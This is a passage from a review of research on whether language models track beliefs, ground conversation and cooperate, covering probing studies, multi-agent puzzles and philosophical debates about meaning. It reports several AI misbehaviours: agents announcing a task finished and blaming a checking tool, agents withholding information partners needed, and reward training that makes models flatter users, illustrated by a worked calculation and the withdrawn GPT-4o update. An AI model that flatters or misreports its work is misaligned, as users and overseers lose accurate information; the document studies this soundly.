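| Noor did not see the swap | False in fact, true to Noor | True in fact, false to Noor |

The researchers recorded the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. For each head they fitted

*ŷ* = σ(*xW* + *b*),

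where *x* is the head's activity, *W* and *b* are numbers learned from examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. They trained one set of probes to tell whether the statement was true in fact, and another to tell whether it was true according to Noor.

Many heads contained enough information to tell what was actually true. Probes on most heads identified Noor's view no better than chance, but probes on a small group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Her view depends on both whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement mentions, so a probe can't reach that accuracy by detecting only one of these. A weighted sum can't work out her view from the two facts separately, so the network must already have combined them.

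That still doesn't show that the network uses the result, because a probe may detect Noor's belief in activity that has no effect on the model's answer.

Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened while the model answered questions, shifting the activity of the most informative heads in a direction that a probe had identified. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy on questions about what characters believe.

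| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "True to the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "True to the character but false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The third row illustrates the objection. Probes could decode the character's belief from these heads, but pushing the activity along the direction the probes found made almost no difference. The last push doubled accuracy on false beliefs, so at least some of what the probes detected affects the model's answers.

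However, the push may only have made the model more likely to answer that characters are mistaken. In DeepSeek-7B, another small model, a similar push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both versions answered correctly barely changed, from 37% to 38%. Mistral's result is better evidence, because the model answered both versions correctly for many more stories.

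### How a model keeps Carla's drink apart from Bob's

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and worked out a sequence of steps by which a model tracks beliefs. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, giving it short stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

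For every word, the network keeps a list of numbers that each of its 80 layers updates. Attention heads let the list for a later word take in information from earlier ones. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers as follows:

1. It marks each character, object and drink with an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first", while Carla, the cup and coffee are each "second".
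2. Attention copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to coffee's own ID.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the last word of the prompt. Attention matches them to the IDs stored at "coffee" and retrieves coffee's own ID, "second drink".
4. The model uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the model has put one copy of a label where the information is and another where it will use that information. This makes sense for a network that processes the story before the question.

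If the question is instead what Bob believes the cup contains, no drink has the IDs of both Bob and the cup, and the correct answer is "unknown". But if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model gives that sentence its own ID. A third lookback uses that ID to bring in information about Carla, and the model can answer "coffee". The researchers are less certain about exactly what this third lookback retrieves.

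The researchers tested the account by copying the model's activity at the last word of one run into the run about beer and coffee. In the run they copied from, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink.

- When they copied it from the layers after the 56th, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". By then, the model had already retrieved the word.
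- When they copied it from any layer between the 34th and the 52nd, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. What they had copied was "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

The second result is a good reply to the objection about probes because it shows that the model uses this information. The account also predicted in advance which wrong answer the swap would produce, and the effects were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

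All 80 stories had two characters and two objects, and the model already answered questions about them correctly. A character in these stories can lack knowledge but can't hold a false belief, although the researchers report that the mechanism also appears in a set of stories that includes false beliefs. The first two lookbacks also aren't specific to minds, since a model could use the same steps to answer "What did Carla pour into the cup?"

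### Whether hints and beliefs use the same components

To understand "It's cold in here" as a request, a listener must infer what the speaker wants. If models learned about minds in a general way, the components they use for false-belief stories should also help them understand hints like this one. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tested this prediction in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026).

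They first compared 48 models on theory-of-mind tests and on tests of pragmatics, such as understanding what someone implies. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language ability did.

The researchers then compared the internal activity of 20 of the models on stories that call for theory of mind, such as one about a man whose keys someone had moved, and stories that don't, such as one about a printed bus timetable that had gone out of date. They found the units (single numbers in that activity) that differed most between the two kinds of story and set them to zero, up to 1% of all units. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units that responded about equally to both kinds.

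Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by more than in the control, while general language ability did not reliably get worse. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this suggestive evidence for shared components. But on the scale of their statistical model, the loss was 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than in the control. Most of the loss apparently came from switching off units at all, regardless of which ones. The researchers also couldn't establish that pragmatics declined more than general language ability.

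The units found with stories about communication should have mattered most for pragmatics, but they didn't have the predicted effect. Switching off the units found with false-belief stories did similar damage to entity tracking, which means following where things are as a text describes changes. So the shared components may keep track of things in general, including who has seen what. This fits the first two lookbacks and resembles Apperly and Butterfill's simpler system, which works without representing beliefs.

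### What pretraining supplies and post-training adds

Pretraining alone can produce some sensitivity to false beliefs. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of open models, at different points in pretraining. One model did better than chance on false-belief tasks only after about an eighth of its training text. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for mechanisms inside other models. The system found attention heads that help a model answer questions about beliefs. Disabling some of these heads hurt the model's answers about what a person believes more and more as pretraining went on.

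Evidence about post-training is mixed. In the 41-model study, instruction-trained models were not reliably better than models with only pretraining, after allowing for size. Asking these models a question instead of asking them to complete a sentence helped by only about 3 percentage points. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that post-training helped across their tests, but less than moving from a small model to a medium-sized one. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that a model's representations of belief become more reliable with instruction training as well as with size.

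None of this covers the newest kind of post-training, in which developers reward models for completing long tasks. Slater and colleagues suggested such training might explain why GPT-5 was so much better than other models at creating false beliefs. The work on mechanisms can't settle the matter either, because Zhu and Prakash studied models that had already been through post-training.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think that a model learns to simulate many different characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their article, *The Persona Selection Model*, appeared on a research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

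An experiment that Andreas describes fits this idea. Stephanie Lin and colleagues tested models on questions that people often get wrong, and the models answered truthfully about 38% of the time. That figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. A prompt can select a character for one conversation, and according to Marks and colleagues, post-training makes the selection last.

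If this account is right, much of an assistant's ability to understand its users comes from predicting how characters in text understand each other. But the account is only about where the ability came from, and the ability may work less well with a person who is typing a reply than with characters in a story.

### What text leaves out

When an adult asks a child, "Can you give me that?", the child can see where the adult is looking and what the adult does if handed the wrong toy. A transcript of the exchange contains only the words. Andreas points out that language models lack this social and perceptual context, which children use to connect what people say with what they think.

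Some of it does get into text, because novelists write things like "she glanced at the door", but they mention only the glances that matter to the story. Writers also leave out whatever they expect readers to know already, so common ground is especially likely to be missing. Timing mostly disappears too. If someone asks a friend to help him move house and she pauses for two seconds before saying "Of course", he may realise that she would rather not, but in writing her answer looks like a cheerful yes.

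Wording is an imperfect guide to what someone wants. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, point out that people can ask for the same thing in many ways, and that their phrasing also reflects mood and personality. They reworded requests by translating them through several languages and back into English, then measured how much five models' responses varied with a request's purpose and how much with its wording. Purpose typically accounted for more of the variation in larger models than in smaller ones, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

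Pretraining also provides no feedback from a partner. A speaker who sees a puzzled face can try again, and learns something about what her listener didn't know. In pretraining, the next word is fixed whatever the model predicts. Post-training adds ratings and rewards, but these usually come after a whole answer or task, so they give the model little information about which sentence confused the reader.

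Models trained on video as well as text have access to some of the missing cues. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that probes could decode a character's beliefs from many attention heads in one such model, LLaVA-Next-Video. This result doesn't show how much training on video contributed, because the model's language component had also learned from text.

It is also unclear how much these cues matter for understanding false beliefs. Deaf adults who grew up without a shared language failed false-belief tests despite a lifetime of watching faces and gestures. Yet people with language outperformed all 41 models, most of which had trained on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. Trott and colleagues mention perception, social interaction and innate constraints as possible reasons for this gap. They suggest testing each one by building it into the training or design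 of language models and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

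## Whether language models can attend and work jointly

Tomasello thinks the ability to do things jointly sets humans apart, and tests of belief tracking don't measure that ability. A poker player carefully tracks her opponents' beliefs but doesn't share a goal with them. Similarly, a model that can give Olivia a false belief about a laptop may still be a poor partner for her.

Nobody can observe a shared goal directly, but joint work has visible signs. Suppose two people are putting up a wardrobe. Besides intending to do it together, as Bratman's conditions require, they will probably

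- check that they mean the same panel by "the back", and sort it out if they don't;
- divide the work, so that one holds the panel while the other drives in the screws;
- notice when the other has lost her place in the instructions;
- help with the other's part, for instance by passing a screw before she asks for it;
- agree that they have finished before either walks off.

There is plenty of evidence about how language models do the first of these, and much less about the rest.

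### Asking what someone means

People build common ground by asking what someone meant, asking to hear more, or saying "I see". In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for these moves in human conversations involving emotional support, English lessons or appeals for charity. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, given the conversation up to that point. Its replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain one of the moves. When a student said that being leader of the class was like being a president or mayor, the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulated the student and remarked on the responsibility.

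Shaikh and colleagues concluded that preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people rate highly, makes the problem worse, but their evidence is mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, a Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20% of its turns before preference training and 16% after, but it said things like "I see" more often after the training.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied records of real people using chatbots. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%, and users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. The difference in clarification requests doesn't by itself show a failing in the models, because users and assistants have different jobs. In conversations where a person played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns.

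Users had to correct the assistant in 18% of their turns with a model, but in only 3% with a human assistant. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one set of records, about 12% of users' first messages already dealt with a misunderstanding, and after such a message, the next one had a 30% chance of doing so too.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still tend to guess. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave ambiguous requests to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For example, "senior" employees could mean senior in age, rank or years of service. A program played a user who had one interpretation in mind and revealed it only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. The table gives GPT-5.4's averages per conversation on general-knowledge questions.

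| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Length in turns | Conversations with no wrong assumptions or needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Ask if anything is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Detailed advice based on earlier mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.1 | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6, without instructions, did about as well as GPT-5.4. When told to ask questions, GPT-5.4 often asked about things it had already raised or the user had already settled, which is a failure to keep track of common ground. If the user can correct a wrong answer in one line, a guess may take less of her time than a question, but guessing is a worse policy when an agent is about to delete her files.

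Language models can notice that a question is ambiguous and still not ask what the user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions like "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models said such questions were ambiguous about 60 to 80% of the time when asked. But they nearly always just answered when given the questions themselves, and even the Claude models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. This resembles the model that predicts its opponent will play rock and then fails to play paper. However, most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60 to 80% figure overstates how much ambiguity they noticed.

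When a user asks for clarification, the model has to tell whether the user is confused or disagrees. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), GPT and Claude were still right on 97% of answerable questions after such a request, while Mistral's accuracy dropped to 40% and DeepSeek's to 37%. On unanswerable questions, though, DeepSeek had the best final score, 54%. A model that changes its answer whenever a user questions it will correct some mistakes but also give up correct answers.

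### When a request arrives in pieces

Common ground also has to last beyond one question. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored on average 39% lower than when they got everything at once. They tended to fill in missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then rely on it even after new information had shown it to be wrong.

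Newer models have fixed some of this. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at least 85% accurate in every kind of multi-turn coding conversation. Accuracy fell further in maths, database queries and tasks that required actions.

The same experiments tested whether models keep track of what the two parties have decided. When a user proposed a change and then dropped it, accuracy across eight models was 8 points lower than in conversations without a proposal. Two people who discuss moving the wardrobe and decide against it still know where it goes. Accuracy fell almost as much when the user proposed and rejected the change in a single message, so the models had more trouble working out which decision stood than remembering earlier turns.

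Other recent results also show losses, though the tasks differ too much from those of 2025 to show whether models have improved. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, had ten models answer questions using a document search. Revealing the question in pieces lowered scores by about 12% when the search used everything the user had said, and by 16% when it used only the latest message. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The scoring may explain part of the drop, because the judge did not see the evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests.

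Training can remove much of the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, worked with five fairly small models in two stages. They first trained each model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for what is missing. Then they gave the same problem to two copies of the model, one with all the information in a single message and the other with a conversation. They adjusted the second copy so that the probabilities it gave to each token of the final answer moved closer to those of the first. They measured success by

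*R* = (after − before) / (single − before),

where "before" and "after" are the scores in conversation before and after training, and "single" is the original score when everything comes in one message. A model that went from 50% to 74% in conversation and scored 80% in a single message would have an *R* of 24/30, or 0.8. On maths problems, *R* was between 0.75 and 1.

In the second stage, each model learned from its own answers, so these models already had most of the ability they needed. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the loss in another way, by training models to keep a short running summary. The trained models did better even when they could see the whole conversation.

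In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), five families of models scored 7 to 14 points higher when they could reason before replying, but the gains were smallest on tests of whether they would wait before acting.

### Two agents and one puzzle

In all these tests, the user has a goal and the model helps the user reach it. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) instead gave two agents a common goal that neither could reach alone. Both agents were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and they had 30 turns to solve each puzzle by exchanging text messages.

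| Puzzle | What each partner can see and do | GPT-4o pairs | People on related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | One sees a row of four abstract shapes; the other has to reproduce it without seeing it | 34% | 78–96% |
| Map | One sees a map with obstacles; the other has to reach the destination without seeing it | 55% | about 87% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles | 73% | about 80–90% |
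| Scenes | Each sees a picture with two objects missing, and they have to find all four differences | 80% | about 70–85% |

The human figures come from other experiments with different rules, so they are only a rough guide. The agents solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. Agents still working at turn 12 had a 37% chance of success, and those still working at turn 20 had a 19% chance.

To find out what went wrong, Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in every conversation, including the successful ones. They then grouped the 1,621 errors by similarity:

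- failing to check how the task stood, 35%;
- failing to act on feedback, 21%;
- giving vague or repetitive descriptions, 17%;
- losing track of what they had tried, 15%;
- reasoning badly about space, 6%;
- misreading the picture, 6%.

Most of these failures come from managing the work poorly rather than from misreading the puzzle. However, a model that misreads a picture may also miss the mistake when it reviews the conversation, so the last figure could be too low.

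Failing to act on feedback was the clearest sign of trouble, occurring in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. One agent submitted a row of shapes and learned that two were wrong. It tried a different row, which also had two wrong, and then resubmitted the first.

The conversations also show that agents can be poor at noticing when a partner is lost. In one scene puzzle, an agent reported a pink flip-flop as missing, then reported it again after learning that this was wrong. Its partner mentioned "some items near the towel", which was too vague to help. People who work together tend to rely too much on their own point of view, but these agents sometimes gave way to a partner even when they were right. They also sounded confident when they had little reason to be, so neither could easily tell that the other needed help.

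Some pairs also misjudged when they were finished. In one grid puzzle, both agents agreed that they were done, as partners should, but the grids still had one difference. The checking tool reported it, but the agents announced that the grids matched and blamed the tool.

*PARLEY* provides little evidence about whether agents can divide roles, because the experimenters assigned the roles by giving each agent different tools. Tomasello expects partners who share a goal to understand both roles well enough to swap them, so a better test would exchange the tools halfway through. Helping is also hard to assess when an agent can assist its partner only by describing things. Hernandez and Wilson cite a description of language models as "passive responders", which wait for a prompt instead of contributing unasked. This description fits the house tasks, in which agents, some of them running newer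 models, kept back information that a partner needed.

Adding advice to the agents' instructions, such as to treat their first interpretation as a guess and to change strategy after two failures, raised success to 70.5% in 200 further conversations. An improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the gain on any single puzzle could be. But the advice would also help someone working alone. It would be useful to test one agent with all the information, as Cadet and colleagues did in a similar puzzle game called AsymPuzl. If a single agent also struggles with the abstract shapes, cooperation isn't the main difficulty.

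### Partners who learned different habits

Researchers have long used games to study cooperation between artificial agents. In Overcooked, players share a kitchen and have to keep out of each other's way. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few restricted hints. A player who receives a hint has to work out why her partner chose that one. If he points out her only red card, he may mean that she should play it now.

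In *Multi-Agent Language Models*, Vaithilingam Sudhakar (2024) converted Hanabi into text to study whether language models can act on a partner's intentions. He notes that agents trained with different methods settle on different strategies and do worse when paired with each other. Methods that work for two players can also fail when a third joins.

A high score between agents that trained together is therefore weak evidence that they understand each other, because they may just have the same habits. The same applies to two copies of GPT-4o. People have habits too, but they can often work out a stranger's, and can ask if they can't. Pairing models from different companies would be a better test, particularly if the task required a convention that neither had used before.

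### From a shared object to a shared word

*From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) proposes a mathematical account of how two individuals could come to use the same word when neither can see what the other sees. The agents in the paper are small statistical models, not language models.

Suppose Ann and Ben look at an object from different sides. Half of all objects are cups and half are balls. A cup looks cup-like to each of them nine times in ten, and a ball does so one time in ten. If they were looking at unrelated objects, both would have a cup-like impression with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. If they are looking at the same object, the probability is

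0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

So Ann's impression is evidence about Ben's, although she has no access to it. Taniguchi and colleagues measure the connection by

*V* = log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where *a* and *b* are the two impressions. With natural logarithms, *V* is log(0.41/0.25), or about 0.49, when both impressions are cup-like. It is about −1.02 when they differ, because that is rarer with a shared object than with separate ones.

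In this example, the whole connection comes from the kind of object they are looking at. A word for the kind could therefore carry everything that their impressions have in common. At first, each agent sorts its impressions into groups and numbers them on its own, so Ann's word 1 may be Ben's word 3. They then play a naming game:

1. Ann proposes a word that fits her impression of the object.
2. Ben compares how well the new word and his current word fit his own impression.
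3. He always accepts a word that fits at least as well. If it fits only a ninth as well, he accepts it one time in nine.
4. He updates his idea of what the word covers, and they swap roles.

In a simulation with 256 objects of four kinds, agents that played this game agreed on words more often than agents that accepted every proposal or exchanged no proposals. Their words also matched the real kinds better. Similar agents learned to name ten scanned objects from different camera angles, though the researchers scored them only on images the agents had trained on.

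The account explains how a common object can make a common word useful, but it leaves out much of what Tomasello means by joint attention. It assumes that both agents are looking at the same object and that objects come in a fixed set of kinds. It doesn't include mutual awareness, so the two strangers at the bus stop would meet its conditions as soon as both were watching the cyclist, before either glanced at the other. The agents also have no motive to cooperate, because they exchange words on a schedule. Taniguchi and colleagues say that mutual awareness and the motive to cooperate remain questions for an expanded model. Their result suggests that conventional signs can arise without mutual awareness, as long as something else keeps bringing the agents to the same object and making them talk about it.

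### Whether messages can amount to mutual awareness

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated without being told to. This does not show that the agents had a shared goal. Agents with the same assignment might exchange information because it helps each of them separately, much as chimpanzees, in Tomasello's account, surround a monkey while each tries to catch it for himself. A shared goal would be a better explanation if an agent that had finished its own part kept working until the others had finished too, or went back for one that had dropped out.

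A sceptic can object that even this would fall short, because programs can react to each other's messages without being aware that they are doing something together. Two thermostats in one room also react to each other, through the temperature, without any such awareness.

One reply is that nobody can observe mutual awareness in people either. Lewis's account of common ground requires only a shared basis, such as an agreement made out loud. If two agents can both read a message, and both have been told so, the message seems as good a basis as an exchange of glances.

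This reply shows that the sceptic can't demand more of machines than of people, but it doesn't show that machines meet the same standard. Researchers credit toddlers with joint activity because of how toddlers behave when, for instance, a partner stops playing or a newcomer points at a toy.

Experimenters could give agents the same tests. They could secretly block one message and see whether the sender, on getting an odd reply, considers that its partner never received it. They could also have a new agent join halfway through and use a phrase whose meaning the first two had settled between themselves. In the Schelling-point tests, most models treated one player's knowledge as shared, which suggests they would do badly on these tests too.

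If mutual awareness means a felt sense of being in something together, as Schmitz describes it, no such test will settle whether a language model has it. People assume that others have this feeling partly because others are built like themselves and grew up in similar ways, and neither reason applies to a language model.

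## Whether a language model wants to tell anyone anything

Someone can be good at tracking what others know without wanting to tell them anything. Apes may be like this. Language models mostly produce information for people, but that doesn't settle whether anything in them resembles a one-year-old's wish to inform. Some philosophers doubt that the models' output means anything.

### Goals before words

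Tomasello's recent work treats shared intentionality as the latest stage in the evolution of agency. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) argues that no organism can be born with a ready response to everything it might meet. Some have evolved to work as feedback control systems, which pursue goals, decide how to reach them in the current situation, and check whether their actions worked. For example, a squirrel that finds its usual branch gone will look for another way across.

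In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), Tomasello distinguishes four types of agent in human ancestry. Roughly, early vertebrates were goal-directed agents that decided whether to act, the first mammals were intentional agents that compared possible actions before choosing, and the first apes were rational agents that could also reflect on how they were deciding. Only early humans became able to share agency with each other. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), Tomasello suggests that attempts to make AI more human-like could profit from studying this history. The agents' architectures differ in kind and become more complex, and humans use language to coordinate their shared agencies.

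On this picture, language comes last, in creatures that already have goals. In language models, the order is reversed. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes brains as optimised for controlling a body through feedback, with prediction as a by-product. Developers first optimise a language model to predict text and only then fit it for control, by connecting it to tools and to software that manages its work. After pretraining, a model has therefore learned what people write when they want to help someone, but it has not had a goal and checked whether it reached it. This order doesn't prove that a model can't acquire goals later.

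### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would say that the question of motive hardly arises, because a model doesn't tell anyone anything. Their argument, which builds on Grice's idea that meaning depends on intention, has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
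2. Language models cannot plausibly have these.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support premise 1 with cases of ambiguity. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners will take her to mean the equipment, yet they expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though the situation suggests the other meaning. Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them.

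Many sentences have a clearer meaning than these, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a general argument. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and it could mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. Conventions narrow this down, but a speaker still has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but in Canadian English it is about footwear. The speaker needn't think about conventions. It is enough that a thought about, say, the animal explains why she says "bat".

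That is a modest requirement, so a good deal depends on premise 2. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for it:

- The software that cuts text into tokens goes by how often letters occur together, and ignores what they mean.
- "Bat" gets the same code whichever kind of bat it refers to.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and has no way of knowing which it is processing.
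- Training only ever teaches a model to predict tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about tokens.

They also compare how Sita and a model would answer a question about getting from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train stops nearby, and her reply comes from this belief and her wish to answer honestly. The model calculates probabilities and picks each token partly at random, so it can give conflicting answers to the same question.

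Some of these reasons are weak. Both meanings of "bat" share a code only when the word enters the network. Each layer then updates the numbers for that word using the words before it, so the two meanings can end up with quite different representations. Nerve cells also lack labels that identify their signals as coming from the eyes or ears. In the story about Carla's coffee, researchers made a model answer "beer" by replacing "second drink" with "first drink" inside the network. What they replaced looks a lot like an internal state that explains what the model writes.

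The point about conflicting answers is better. Sita might word her directions in many ways, but they would all lead the traveller to the same train. A model that recommends the F train once and a wrong train the next time doesn't seem to have had one thing to convey. But this counts against intentions only where the answers vary, and for many questions models give the same answer every time, in different words.

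*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects more generally to inferring that a system lacks mental states from a description of its mechanism. It treats belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether they apply depends relatively little on how a system works inside, and suggests that we may be justified in attributing both to language models in a limited, graded way. Premise 1 is closer to the mainstream. Even *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), whose title states the opposite conclusion, describes how heavily philosophers rely on speakers' intentions, including to determine which words someone has produced.

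### Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask a narrower question, whether a model's words pick out things in the world. In one of their examples, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In another, a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence, having just read it in a very short article. Gödel actually proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants' trail isn't about anyone.

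Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is false, so neither experience nor knowledge can connect his use of the name to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen think the name's history connects them, because Luke picked it up from people whose use of it goes back, through many others, to Peano himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

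A language model also gets the name from text that people wrote about Peano. If that is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, it may be enough for the model, provided the model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model seems more like Luke than like the ants, because it uses language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim their argument is decisive.

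Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that history matters but think Luke needs an intention as well. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he uses it for the aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor, although he got the name from people who were. Mandelkern and Linzen, who had expected this objection, answer that the intention must be very thin, no more than a general intention to be part of a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that a model can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a general intention can't determine which kind of bat Sita means.

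That is right about "bat", but it matters much less for a name like "Peano". The aardvark's owner has also decided to depart from common usage. His case shows that such a decision can break the connection between a name and its bearer, but it doesn't show that everyone else needs a special intention to keep it.

If a language model's outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye propose that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the words as if a competent speaker had produced them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat can. The reader assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. This assumption is much like the presumption of relevance in Sperber and Wilson's theory, except that the reader applies it to words that nobody meant.

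Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald prefer to compare a model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copy is meaningful only because the copier leaves Carson's text intact, which a language model doesn't do. Whoever is right, a device can evidently produce meaningful words without wanting anyone to know anything. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether the model itself, rather than its words, refers to Peano. So even if a model's words do refer, it doesn't follow that the model wants to inform anyone.

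### What ratings reward

If a model does have such a wish, post-training is the likeliest source. In a common method, developers

1. collect pairs of answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer;
2. train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each answer a score;
3. adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

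Developers usually ask raters to prefer helpful and accurate answers, so this does favour informing people. But raters can't always tell what is true, and sometimes they like hearing something else. Suppose a woman asks whether her business plan is sound, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering one, the standard formula gives it a score that is higher by *d*, where

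1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) = 0.6.

That makes *d* about 0.41. In an idealised version of step 3, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by

e<sup>*d*/β</sup>,

where β is a number that sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that started out giving each answer half the time would end up flattering her 98% of the time.

In practice, developers also use other rewards. They can directly reward a correct solution to a maths problem because a program can check it, but no program can check whether a business plan is sound. Developers can also score answers against written guidelines that discourage flattery.

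A disposition produced by reward could still be a motive. Children presumably want to inform others because ancestors who did so fared better, perhaps through their reputations, as Heintz and Scott-Phillips suggest. That origin doesn't make a toddler's wish to help any less real. But a disposition to inform and a disposition to please lead to the same answers whenever people like the truth, so ordinary use reveals little about which one a model has.

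### The dropped pen and the unwelcome answer

One sign of an informative motive is offering information unasked, as when an infant points out a dropped pen before anyone asks. A chatbot produces nothing until someone writes to it, but its answer can still go beyond the question. A user who asks which trains go to the airport may also learn that the line is closed on Sunday. Training will encourage such additions if raters like them.

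In the experiments with simulated houses, agents that had a job to do were less forthcoming and kept back information their partners needed. A closer parallel to the dropped pen would be an agent that, while reformatting a list of invoices, finds one the client has paid twice. Mentioning this would not help with the formatting. Researchers could compare how often the agent mentions the double payment with how often it mentions something the client obviously knows.

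That comparison would also test whether a model adapts what it tells people to the information they lack. Models seem to have much of what this requires. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) treats a message sender's goal as something that a simple classifier can read from a network's activity and that affects the network's behaviour. Its results include a model that had only been pretrained, which supports Andreas's idea that predicting text leads a network to represent the agent that produced it. But the models represented the sender's intent more reliably than they acted on it.

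Indifference is probably not the main explanation for this gap between knowing and doing, although a person who knew what somebody needed and didn't care would behave the same way. When models predict that an opponent will play rock, they also fail to play paper in games they are supposed to win, where helping isn't involved.

Cases in which people would rather hear something untrue are the most revealing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI thought that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers had contributed to the problem.

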